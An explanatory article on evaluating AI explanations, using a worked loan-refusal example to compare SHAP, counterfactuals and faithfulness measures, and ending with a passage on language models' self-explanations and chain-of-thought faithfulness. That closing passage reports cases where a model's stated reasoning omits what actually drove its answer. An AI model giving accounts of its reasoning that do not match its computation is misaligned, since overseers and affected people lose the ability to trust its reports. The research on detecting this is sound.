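# Evaluating explanations and the quality of AI decisions: who sets the standard and how it is measured

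## What is judged: AI decisions, their explanations and the trust they are meant to earn

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, what illness a patient has and which benefit claims need a closer look. An AI decision is an outcome for a person or a case that a model's output determines or strongly influences. An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why the model produced that output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for producing explanations, in the hope that policymakers, companies and the public will then trust AI systems that deserve it.

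In every such case, whether the explanation is good is a separate question from whether the decision is good. The answers can differ, as a single refused loan is enough to show, but it is easy to mistake one for the other.

### From a score to a refusal

Many models output a number, which the organisation compares with a cut-off to make a decision. When a person applies for a loan, for example, the lender's model estimates the log-odds of default, or failure to repay. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. Zero means even odds, and lower numbers mean safer borrowers. The reference case for comparison is an approved applicant with a long and clean record, whose log-odds of default are −8, or about one chance in 3,000. The new applicant differs from that person in four respects.

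| | Change in log-odds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | | −8 |
| Short credit history together with high card use | +4 | −4 |
| A delinquency (a payment the applicant missed in the past) | +3 | −1 |
| Recent credit inquiries (checks by other lenders) | +2.5 | 1.5 |

The lender refuses anyone who scores above −2, which corresponds to about a 12% chance of default. The model gives this applicant a score of 1.5, or about an 82% chance, so the lender refuses. These numbers are made up for illustration. A short history and high card use together add the 4 points in the second row, but neither adds anything alone.

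The additions come from patterns in the records of past borrowers, but the lender chooses the cut-off. If the lender had set it at 2, it would have approved the same person with the same score. Deployed systems often add further steps between the model and the outcome. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, mention business rules, black lists and logic that combines the predictions of several models. An explanation of the score alone may therefore miss what determined the decision.

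Anyone can check the applicant's sum by hand, and people could inspect early AI systems in much the same way. These systems reasoned by logical steps over symbols that people could more or less read, and a trace of those steps could serve as an explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from DARPA, the US military's research agency, attributes the later difficulty of understanding AI systems to AI's success. The older systems were brittle and expensive to build. Machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from data, worked much better, but it stored what it learned in internal representations that people cannot readily interpret.

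*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, contrasts linear regression, where one can see how each input affects the output, with deep neural networks. A deep neural network passes the inputs through several hidden layers, where thousands of parameters or more interact in non-linear ways, so nobody can conclusively attribute the output to particular combinations of inputs. The applicant's 4 points are a very small example of such an interaction. People can follow only about seven rules or nodes, according to research the paper cites. Commercial arrangements add to the problem. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers.

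A lender can respond either by using an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, such as a short decision tree, or by keeping the opaque model and adding a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has been trained. DARPA saw an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, in that the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrated this trade-off with a graph in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, but they called the graph "notional".

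Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, raise a harder objection to post-hoc explanations. If a second, simpler model matched the opaque one completely, the opaque one would no longer be opaque, so the second model must either misrepresent the first or match it to an unknown degree. This argument is strongest against stand-in models and weaker against a statement that a different input would have produced a different output, since anyone with access to the model can check that by running it.

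### The forms an explanation can take

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. The applicant's score is 9.5 points above the reference case, and the shares should add up to that difference. The delinquency gets 3 points and the inquiries get 2.5. The other 4 points come from history and card use together, so the method needs a rule for dividing them. SHAP, a common method based on an idea from game theory, in effect switches the applicant's inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. Whichever of history and card use is switched on second adds 4 points, and the first adds nothing, so each gets 2. LIME, another common method, feeds the model slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and fits a simpler model to the results.

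A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. With low card use, the applicant's score would have been −2.5 and the lender would have approved the loan, even though card use had a share of only 2 in the attribution. Without the delinquency, which had the largest share, the score would have been −1.5 and the lender would still have refused. Both explanations are accurate, because the attribution divides up the score while the counterfactual identifies a change that would have moved it across the cut-off.

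A decision can have more than one counterfactual explanation. A longer history, or a file with neither the delinquency nor the inquiries, would also have led to approval. Someone has to choose which explanation the applicant hears, and Martens and colleagues show how that choice can go wrong. In their example, a lender tells a woman that she needed a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan, but withholds the equally true explanation that the model would have approved a man.

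When the input is an image, an explanation can highlight the region that most influenced the output, such as a patch on a chest X-ray. In a loan case, the closest equivalent would be a highlighted line on a scanned bank statement. An explanation can also be a similar example, such as the file of an earlier borrower who had much the same record and defaulted. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a related form, which identifies the training case that most influenced the output.

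The last kind of explanation is a set of written reasons, for example that the applicant's credit history is short for the balances on the cards, that there is a missed payment on file, and that other lenders have recently made checks. A clerk can write these reasons, or a template can produce them from the attribution. A language model can also write them. When it gives reasons for its own answer, the result is called a self-explanation, and it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

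### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Policymakers and supervisors want accountability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities, so that supervisors can judge whether the outputs are appropriate and hold the firms responsible for them. Businesses want to adopt AI and comply with the rules, and the same paper calls poor explainability an obstacle to both. A company deploying a system may also want an explanation to show whether the system can inform its employees' decisions and cut costs, while the people affected may want to learn whether it discriminates, according to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023).

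Users, such as the loan officer who sees the score, want to know when to follow the advice. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) defines users broadly, including an insurance company's director and clients as well as the staff who operate the tool. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) separates decision-makers, who need to form appropriate trust in the system, from the people whose lives it affects, who want to seek recourse or contest the result. The second scheme fits the loan example better because the officer may be able to overrule the model, but the applicant cannot.

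Even a single applicant needs different explanations for different aims. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to see what information the lender has on file and how the model used it. To do better next time, the applicant needs a counterfactual about something a person can change, such as card use, rather than the length of a credit history, which increases only with time. The lender has reasons to withhold both kinds of explanation. Martens and colleagues point out that telling someone the income at which the model would have approved the application also discloses the lender's proprietary threshold.

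In practice, few explanations reached any of these people at first. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that explanations were used mainly by machine-learning engineers, to debug models before release. One finance organisation did give attributions to loan officers. The study tabulates only one deployment of counterfactuals, in a model for access to Medicare, and those explanations also went to engineers. Organisations hesitated to show explanations to outsiders partly because the output often clashed with the judgement of their own experts and some explanations could leak private data.

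Research, meanwhile, had come to focus on the user. DARPA's stated aim in 2016 was to let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. It had in mind users such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues record in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that the programme began in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth working on the psychology of explanation, and ended in 2021. Gunning and Aha list questions a user should be able to answer, including "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" Their measures covered the user's satisfaction, understanding of the system, performance on the task and appropriate trust.

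DARPA's standard is "appropriate" trust, so an explanation that made people trust a poor model would count as a failure. The same explanation might do very well on a trust questionnaire, which records people's attitudes but not what they do with the advice. The standard hardly covers the loan applicant, who has no advice to follow or reject. Afroogh and colleagues credit DARPA's programme with bringing post-hoc methods into the mainstream, and find that a decade later researchers still disagree about whom explanations are for, what they should achieve and how to measure success.

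### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly relied on knowing a good explanation when they saw one. They proposed three levels of test, which have become the most widely used way to measure explanations.

The most demanding kind of evaluation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, has real people do the real task. Loan officers, for example, would handle actual applications with and without the explanations, and the experimenter would measure whether the explanations helped them catch more errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing the result with how much an explanation written by a human colleague would have helped.

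Human-grounded tests use people but simplify the task, so that lay volunteers can stand in for experts. Volunteers might pick the better of two explanations. They might also read an explanation along with an applicant's data and predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the model to approve the loan. Functionally grounded tests involve no human participants. The researcher computes a formal property chosen as a proxy for quality, such as the number of inputs an explanation mentions. Most measures of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation represents what the model did, are of this kind.

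Much of the appeal of the simpler levels is that they cost less. DARPA planned similar tiers for its own teams, with automated checks as often as they liked, tests with online crowd workers perhaps monthly, and intensive human trials once a year. But results at one level may not hold at another. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend proxies mainly for kinds of model that tests with people have already validated, and they left open which proxies suit which real tasks. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) cites evidence that realistic trials can give very different results from simplified ones. A high score on a proxy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a loan officer, unless somebody has checked that the proxy predicts results in real use.

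### A good explanation of a bad decision

For their simplified tests, Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to measure the explanation alone, "regardless of the correctness of the associated prediction". This is a sensible way to compare methods of explanation, but it means that a method can score perfectly for explaining a model that nobody should use. Sokol and Vogt observe that evaluators rarely take the quality of the explained model into account. Martens and colleagues make the same point from a credit applicant's perspective, distinguishing why the system denied the applicant credit, which depends on the model, from why the applicant is not creditworthy, which depends on their finances. The model may capture those finances only through rough proxies.

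We can roughly define a good explanation as one that tells the applicant accurately and clearly what raised or lowered the score, and a good decision as one the lender could defend knowing the correct facts. The explanation and the decision can each be good or bad, which gives four possible combinations.

If the file is accurate and the risk estimate is sound, the refusal is a good decision. A letter that names the delinquency, the inquiries and the combined effect of a short history and high card use explains it well. If the letter instead cited a lack of "employment stability", which the model never used (the example is from Martens and colleagues), the decision would be just as good but the explanation would be bad. The applicant might stay in a job they dislike for two years, reapply and be refused again.

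In the third case, the credit bureau has mixed up two people, and the delinquency and the inquiries belong to a stranger. The applicant's proper score is −4, about a 2% chance of default and well under the cut-off, so the refusal is a bad decision. A letter that lists the delinquency and the inquiries is still a good explanation, because it describes exactly what the model did, and it allows the applicant to reply that the missed payment was somebody else's. The fourth case combines the mixed-up file with the letter about employment. The applicant then has no reason to check the credit file, and the mistake may stand for years. Sokol and Vogt call an explanation dangerous when it is effective but incorrect, and a believable letter about employment would fit that description.

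*Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes wrong data from flaws in an algorithm's decision logic. The mixed-up file is an error of the first kind, which is easier to find. Suppose instead that every entry in the file is correct, but that a short history with high card use does little to predict default among people who, like the applicant, have recently moved to the country. The letter would be just as accurate, but nothing in the applicant's own papers would reveal the mistake. Finding it would require the repayment records of many other borrowers.

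## Faithfulness: whether an explanation describes what the model did

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with a particular input. The letter about the applicant's employment fails this standard. Lenders in the United States need faithful explanations because the law requires them to state their main reasons for refusing credit. Developers need faithful explanations to find out which input misled a model, and doctors need them to see whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence.

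The employment example is easy to check, because anyone with a list of the model's inputs can see that employment is not on it. It is much harder to tell whether an explanation gives the right weight to inputs that the model did use. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that researchers have no known correct answer to compare an explanation with, because if they knew what mattered to a model, they would not have to estimate it. They have to test explanations indirectly, and they have invented many ways to do so. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) found 362 publications on measures of explanation quality that need no human participants. It sorted the measures into 41 groups, covering faithfulness and other properties, and found no consensus on which to use.

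### How Shapley values divide up the score

The rule behind SHAP is the Shapley value, which shares a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Suppose a model has m factors, and let s(S) be its score when the factors in the set S have the applicant's values and all the others have the values of the reference case. The share of factor i is

φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ) × ( s(S plus i) − s(S) )

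where |S| is the number of factors in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, which makes the sum an average over all orders.

The loan's four factors can be switched on in 24 orders. High card use adds 4 points in the 12 orders where the short history comes before it and nothing in the other 12, so its average share is 2 points. The other shares are still 2 for the short history, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries.

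In 2022 Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed that lenders choose their stated reasons in this way, and the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that a lender can name in a letter, divides the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile among those factors, and reports the ones with the largest shares. If the letter has room for two reasons, it lists the delinquency and the inquiries.

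Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) give the fullest analysis of this procedure in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, and they devised the pattern of a joint effect of 4 points beside separate effects of 3 and 2.5. They object that the letter omits the two factors whose correction would help most. Low card use alone would have reversed the refusal, as the counterfactual explanation showed, but correcting either factor named in the letter would not have. If the credit bureau had misreported the card balance, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

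### Measures that remove or keep inputs

Most measures of faithfulness change some of the inputs and record how the model's score changes. In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues introduced two widely used measures for models that classify text, where the explanation is a selection of words. Let s(x) be the score for the actual input x, and let R be the set of inputs the explanation names.

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

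sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Removing the named inputs should lower the score a lot if they mattered, so high comprehensiveness is good. Removing everything else should barely lower the score if the named inputs were enough to produce the output, so low sufficiency is good, even though the name suggests the opposite. A lender cannot delete card use from a credit file the way one can delete words from a text, so here "removing" a factor means giving it the reference applicant's value.

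| Two reasons in the letter | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Points above the reference case that the two keep | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Delinquency and card use | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Inquiries and card use | 6.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Short history and card use | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

The letter about the delinquency and the inquiries ranks first by sufficiency. By comprehensiveness, it ranks below the letter about the delinquency and card use, and only the letter about history and card use ranks lower. The rankings differ because card use and a short history contribute 4 points only when both are present. Removing card use therefore takes away all 4 points, but keeping card use without the short history preserves none of them. These figures are exact, so more careful measurement would not make the two rankings agree.

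The size of the difference also depends on the scale. DeYoung and colleagues used probabilities, not log-odds. On that scale, removing the delinquency and the inquiries lowers the chance of default by about 80 percentage points, and removing the delinquency and card use lowers it by about 81. The order is the same, but the difference almost disappears. No pair is sufficient in the everyday sense, because even the best one, kept alone, gives a score of −2.5, at which the lender would have approved the loan.

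Comprehensiveness and sufficiency take account only of which inputs an explanation names. Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues, also tests the numbers that an attribution assigns:

infidelity = the average of ( φ·I − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) )²

Here I is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the evaluator chooses, and φ·I is the fall in score that the attribution predicts for that change. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better. Suppose each change resets one of the four factors to its reference value. The Shapley shares predict a fall of 2 for card use and 2 for history, when the true fall is 4 for each, and they are right about the other two factors. Their infidelity is 2. An attribution of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 would have an infidelity of zero. But if the evaluator adds a fifth change that resets all four factors together, the second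 attribution predicts a fall of 13.5 when the true fall is 9.5. Its infidelity rises to 3.2, while that of the Shapley shares falls to 1.6, so the Shapley shares now score better.

Deletion and insertion curves test the whole ranking. For a deletion curve, the evaluator removes inputs from the most important to the least and records the score after each step. A common summary is the average fall over L steps:

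average fall = ( 1 / (L + 1) ) × Σ ( s(x) − s(x without the top k inputs) ), for k from 0 to L

If the evaluator removes the inputs in the order the Shapley shares suggest (delinquency, inquiries, card use, history), the total fall goes through 0, 3, 5.5, 9.5 and 9.5, averaging 5.5. Moving card use to the front gives 0, 4, 7, 9.5 and 9.5, for a better average of 6. An insertion curve starts from the reference case and restores the inputs in order of importance, and a good ranking recovers the original score quickly. The Shapley order does better on this test, because restoring the delinquency first brings the score up to −5, while restoring card use first leaves it at −8.

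Shanklin and colleagues prove that such conflicts are possible in general. Their proof compares three attributions of the same output from a model with four on-off inputs. One attribution is best by infidelity, another by sufficiency and the third by comprehensiveness. The model's score never falls when an input is switched on, so the conflict does not depend on erratic behaviour.

### The choice of reference case

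All these figures compare the applicant with someone who has a long and clean record. If the reference applicant also has a short history, but low card use, that person's score is still −8, because a short history adds nothing by itself. Card use now adds 4 points in every order and history adds none, so card use becomes the leading reason. If the comparison is with someone who barely passed, with the same short history, delinquency and inquiries but low card use, the gap is only 4 points, all due to card use.

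*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports a similar reversal for a single applicant and model, using simulated credit records. (Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo procedure.) The applicant has a recent serious delinquency and uses 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The delinquency makes the largest contribution when the applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, but revolving credit use does when the comparison is limited to those with more similar delinquency histories, who use 27% of their credit on average.

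For a refusal, Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the cut-off, because the letter has to explain why the lender refused instead of approving and should show applicants where they fell short of the standard. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues' worked example used a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input. In the loan example, a closer reference does not fully settle the explanation. An applicant with high card use and a long history, and otherwise the same record, also passes with −2.5, and comparison with that applicant attributes the whole gap to history.

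Sudjianto and Burakov also insist on replacing the card balance, the credit limit and the percentage of the limit used together. That percentage is the balance divided by the limit, so changing one figure alone would produce a record that no applicant could have.

### Unnatural inputs and the retraining test

Impossible records are a problem for every measure that removes inputs. A model learns from real cases, so its score for an impossible one may change because the case is strange, whether or not the missing input mattered. Hooker and colleagues tested an image classifier that was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained on pictures degraded in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held enough information to recognise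 most of the objects, and most of the original drop came from the pictures being unfamiliar to the model.

A remedy published in 2018, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from both the training and test images, retrains the model from scratch, and then measures its accuracy. In tests on three collections of images, with five training runs for each condition, several popular explanation methods did no better than picking pixels at random. Two methods that combined many noisy estimates did far better.

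Retraining takes computing time, and it also means that the model being tested is no longer the one that produced the explanation. If accuracy falls, the removed inputs probably held useful information, but a lender needs to know whether the original model used that information in refusing an applicant. Duplicate inputs make the test even less reliable. If a credit file records the same missed payment in two places, a retrained model can learn it from whichever entry remains, and the entry that the original model relied on will look unimportant.

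Song, Cha and Seo (2023) identified a more basic weakness in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, updated for a workshop in 2026. They blurred the maps of important pixels before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet one kind of blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. Blurring improved the score just as often on a later variant of the test designed to avoid some of ROAR's flaws.

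The likely cause is that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing a solid patch destroys more of it than removing scattered dots. On photographs of birds, erasing half the pixels as one random rectangle left the retrained model with 28% accuracy, while erasing half at scattered points left it with 71%. Neither set of pixels was chosen using the model. A method may therefore score well on ROAR only because its maps highlight solid patches.

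### Explanations that ignore the model

Another test from 2018 does not remove inputs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues) starts from the premise that an explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. The paper tests saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to the output. The researchers replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the maps at each stage. For the loan, the equivalent would be to scramble the lender's model and ask for a second letter. If it still named the delinquency and the inquiries, the letter could not have been describing the model.

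Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however much of the model was random. GradCAM maps changed as they should, as did plain gradients, which record how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Maps from other methods still showed the outline of the bird in the picture after several layers had become random, but the signs of their values, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the output, no longer matched the originals.

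In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images so that a model could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, much as a reader would expect. A simple edge detector, which uses no model, produced similar maps, so a map can look sensible just because it traces the object in the image.

A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argued that the original tasks had confounded the results. When a picture contains only one object, the maps from a trained model and a random one may both highlight that object. The reply used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed in that setting. It still accepted that an explanation which does not depend on the model is useless for explaining it. A failure under randomisation is therefore a reason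 to re-examine the task, while a pass means only that the explanation depends on the model somehow, and it could still get the delinquency and the card balance the wrong way round.

### Disagreement among methods

Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, so agreement between them often can't substitute for a missing answer key. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such conflicts. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

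Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. Two were tables, one of criminal defendants with 7 inputs and one of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20. The methods sometimes disagreed more on the loan applicants, perhaps because more inputs allow more possible rankings. They also tended to disagree at least as much on a neural network as on a simpler model. For a model that classified news stories, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they ranked large regions of a picture, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, but two methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of almost zero.

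Two explanations can conflict without either being false. For the loan, a method that resets each factor separately gives card use 4 points and the Shapley rule gives it 2, and both describe the model correctly. It is more worrying when one method counts a bankruptcy toward a refusal and another counts it against the same refusal. Even then, one method might be measuring the effect of a very small change to the input and the other the effect of removing it completely.

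Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide to faithfulness, because a faithful explanation may show a model doing something foolish.

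Explanations can also conflict across models that predict equally well. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained models on credit card records from Taiwan and compared how SHAP ranked the inputs in each. The strongest and weakest predictors kept their places, but the ranks of others varied widely. The study sensibly warns lenders against citing an input with an unstable rank as a consistent reason for refusals. However, the variation does not prove that any of the explanations was unfaithful, since two equally accurate models may use the same record differently.

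Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested that possibility in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They trained 85 models on house prices and 85 on wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best model's. SHAP ranked different inputs first in only 10–12% of the pairs of remaining models. For those pairs, they checked whether each model was more sensitive than the other to its own top-ranked input. This check failed in 76% of those pairs for house prices and 66% for wine, so much of the difference between the explanations seems to have come from SHAP rather than the models.

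The same study tested SHAP and LIME on single models. Changing the top-ranked input should move the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one, but it did not in 6% of the house price cases and 20–26% of the wine cases. The sizes of the attributions were less reliable. In 33–70% of cases, the effects of the top two inputs were not in the proportion the attributions implied. Of the inputs that an explanation treated as irrelevant, 26–33% still affected the prediction or the explanation by more than the researchers' tolerance. Both methods did far better than random numbers. Spieker and colleagues caution that a failed check is not always the method's fault, because inputs can interact. Card use, for example, moves the applicant's score by twice its Shapley share. For a refusal letter, these results justify more confidence in which input comes first than in how many points it gets.

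The evidence for SHAP is weaker inside a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) looked at 116 features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken directly. The importance SHAP assigned to a feature correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect of changing it, and had no significant relationship with the direction of the effect.

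### Disagreement among measures

Measures of faithfulness were supposed to settle such conflicts by identifying the best explanation, but three measures produced rankings with little in common when Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) compared them at Capital One, a US bank. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* used five tabular datasets and three attribution methods, each with four kinds of reference case, and added random numbers as a control. The first measure removed inputs in order of importance and recorded how much the model's performance fell, much like a deletion curve. The second, PGI, added random noise to the few most important inputs and recorded how far the prediction moved. The third left the inputs unchanged and rated each set of explanations by its similarity to the others.

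In one of their experiments, they used a simple model whose true attributions they could calculate. They replaced the attributions for a growing share of cases with those from other cases, which should have steadily lowered the faithfulness scores. The removal measure fell steadily, the resemblance measure did so only after half the cases were wrong, and PGI moved both up and down. On another dataset, one setting of PGI scored random numbers higher than a genuine attribution. The best choice of reference case also depended on how many inputs the evaluator disturbed. One was best for up to 11 inputs, another for 12 to 41, and a third beyond that, and no theory indicates how many inputs to disturb.

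Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) note in their review, *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, that results often change when evaluators adjust a test's settings, so a score may reflect the test more than the explanation. Scores for written explanations also depend on the test. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two measures to explanations that four language models wrote for answers to common-sense questions, and on average the measures gave opposite results in 48% of cases.

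*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Tomsett and colleagues' finding that the method ranked first by one measure is often ranked last by another. It recommends treating no single measure as authoritative and reporting several, along with their disagreements. That would stop a company from advertising only its best score. But the lender in the example has to send one letter, and it can't decide which to send from a report that a letter does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness.

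### What the explanation claims

One response is to distrust the measures. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study in which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that some of them "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite researchers who doubt whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for models of networks. On this view, measures of the same property should agree, and if they don't, at least one of them is faulty.

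Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement arises instead because an explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim, and an attribution or a list of reasons leaves unclear which claim is meant. "Delinquency and inquiries" might mean that the refusal depended on these two factors, that they were enough to produce it, or that they account for the largest shares of the gap. Faithfulness requires the claim to be true of the model but does not specify which claim it is. They therefore call the requirement incompletely specified, and the rest has to be determined by what the explanation is used for.

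Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing measures in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. Comprehensiveness makes one comparison, with the inputs named by the explanation removed, and counts a fall in the model's score as favourable. Sufficiency compares the original with a version that keeps only those inputs, and counts a high score as favourable. Infidelity makes many comparisons and averages the squared errors. Each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original measure does. The researchers infer that the measures define different quantities, rather than measuring the same one more or less well.

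The loan example supports their argument, since its two rankings conflict even though every figure is exact. But the argument does not account for everything that Barr and colleagues found. Swapping attributions between borrowers does not make them more accurate under any interpretation, so a measure that sometimes improves with such swaps is a bad one. A retraining test that rewards blurring is also a bad measure. Shanklin and colleagues leave retraining tests out of their scheme, and they allow that some choices, such as the reference case, may be a matter of definition in one setting and of measurement error in another. The distrustful view is right about measures that cannot distinguish a genuine explanation from a scrambled one, but measures that can may conflict simply because they measure different things.

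Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a "main reason" in the refusal letter. Shanklin and colleagues show that the Wells Fargo procedure already implies an answer. Picking the factors with the largest Shapley shares is equivalent to using one particular measure, under which a letter does better if replacing more of its named factors tends to go with larger falls in the score. This measure is appropriate if the main reasons are the factors with the largest shares of the gap. Dividing up joint effects has the advantage of not counting the same 4 points in full against both card use and history. However, the rules on refusal letters do not require shares, and a lender need not say how much each factor contributed.

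The letter is also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances, and for that purpose card use belongs in it. An alternative is to rank each factor by how far the score would fall if that factor alone changed, but this rule fails in a different case. Suppose the model added the 4 points if either the history was short or card use was high. For an applicant with both, changing one would not affect the score, so the rule would give neither factor any importance. The Shapley rule would still give each of them 2. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that works in both cases, and they conclude that a lender using Shapley shares has to explain how the resulting letter serves the applicant.

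Part of the difficulty is that a bare list of two reasons is used to answer several questions. The lender could instead write that the delinquency and the inquiries had the largest separate effects, and that it would have approved the loan with lower card use. Both statements are true, and anyone with access to the model could check them. If the letter must remain a bare list, a lender that chooses its measure after seeing the results can call either list the more faithful one. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish the measure's specification and the reasons for choosing it, so that others can dispute the choice.

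## Reasons that language models give for their own answers

A language model can decide a case and give reasons for its decision. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads the applicant's whole file and replies, "Refuse. The applicant has missed a payment, has high balances on a short credit history and has recently applied to several other lenders." A loan officer might have written the same thing, and most applicants would find it easier to follow than a list of Shapley values.

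Shapley values follow from a fixed procedure, so anyone who recalculates them with the same reference case gets the same shares. A self-explanation is more text from the language model, which generates it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from those likely to come next. This process doesn't check the reasons against the computation that produced the answer. The model may mention the missed payment because it caused the refusal, or because missed payments usually appear in letters refusing loans.

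### Reasons written before and after the answer

In the lender's example, "Refuse" comes first, so the reasons after it cannot have influenced it. The model is by then continuing a text that contains the verdict, and sentences in favour of a refusal are the most likely to follow. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case from research by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table of patterns such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That method correctly gives 95, but the description leaves out the lookup table.

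A model can also write its reasoning before its final answer. The intermediate steps it writes are called a chain of thought, and reasoning models are language models trained to write long ones. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm might work out that the third side is 13 cm, then add the three sides to get 30 cm. The steps can affect the answer because the model writes them first.

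However, the question is still in the model's context, and the answer may depend on it directly. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the naive view as a causal diagram in which the question leads to the reasoning, which leads to the answer. If this diagram were complete, the question could affect the answer only through the reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 whether Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased steps, and checked whether the answer changed. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". The step was evidently not necessary, but it may still have contributed to the original answer, because models often have several routes to an answer and can use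 one when another is blocked. Altered reasoning may also look unlike anything the model would write, the same problem that impossible credit records cause for attributions.

### The hint test

The most common test changes the question without editing the model's reasoning. The tester records the model's answers to a set of questions, then repeats the questions with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is C. The tester keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, because the hint presumably caused the switch. The result is the proportion of those cases in which the written reasoning mentions the hint.

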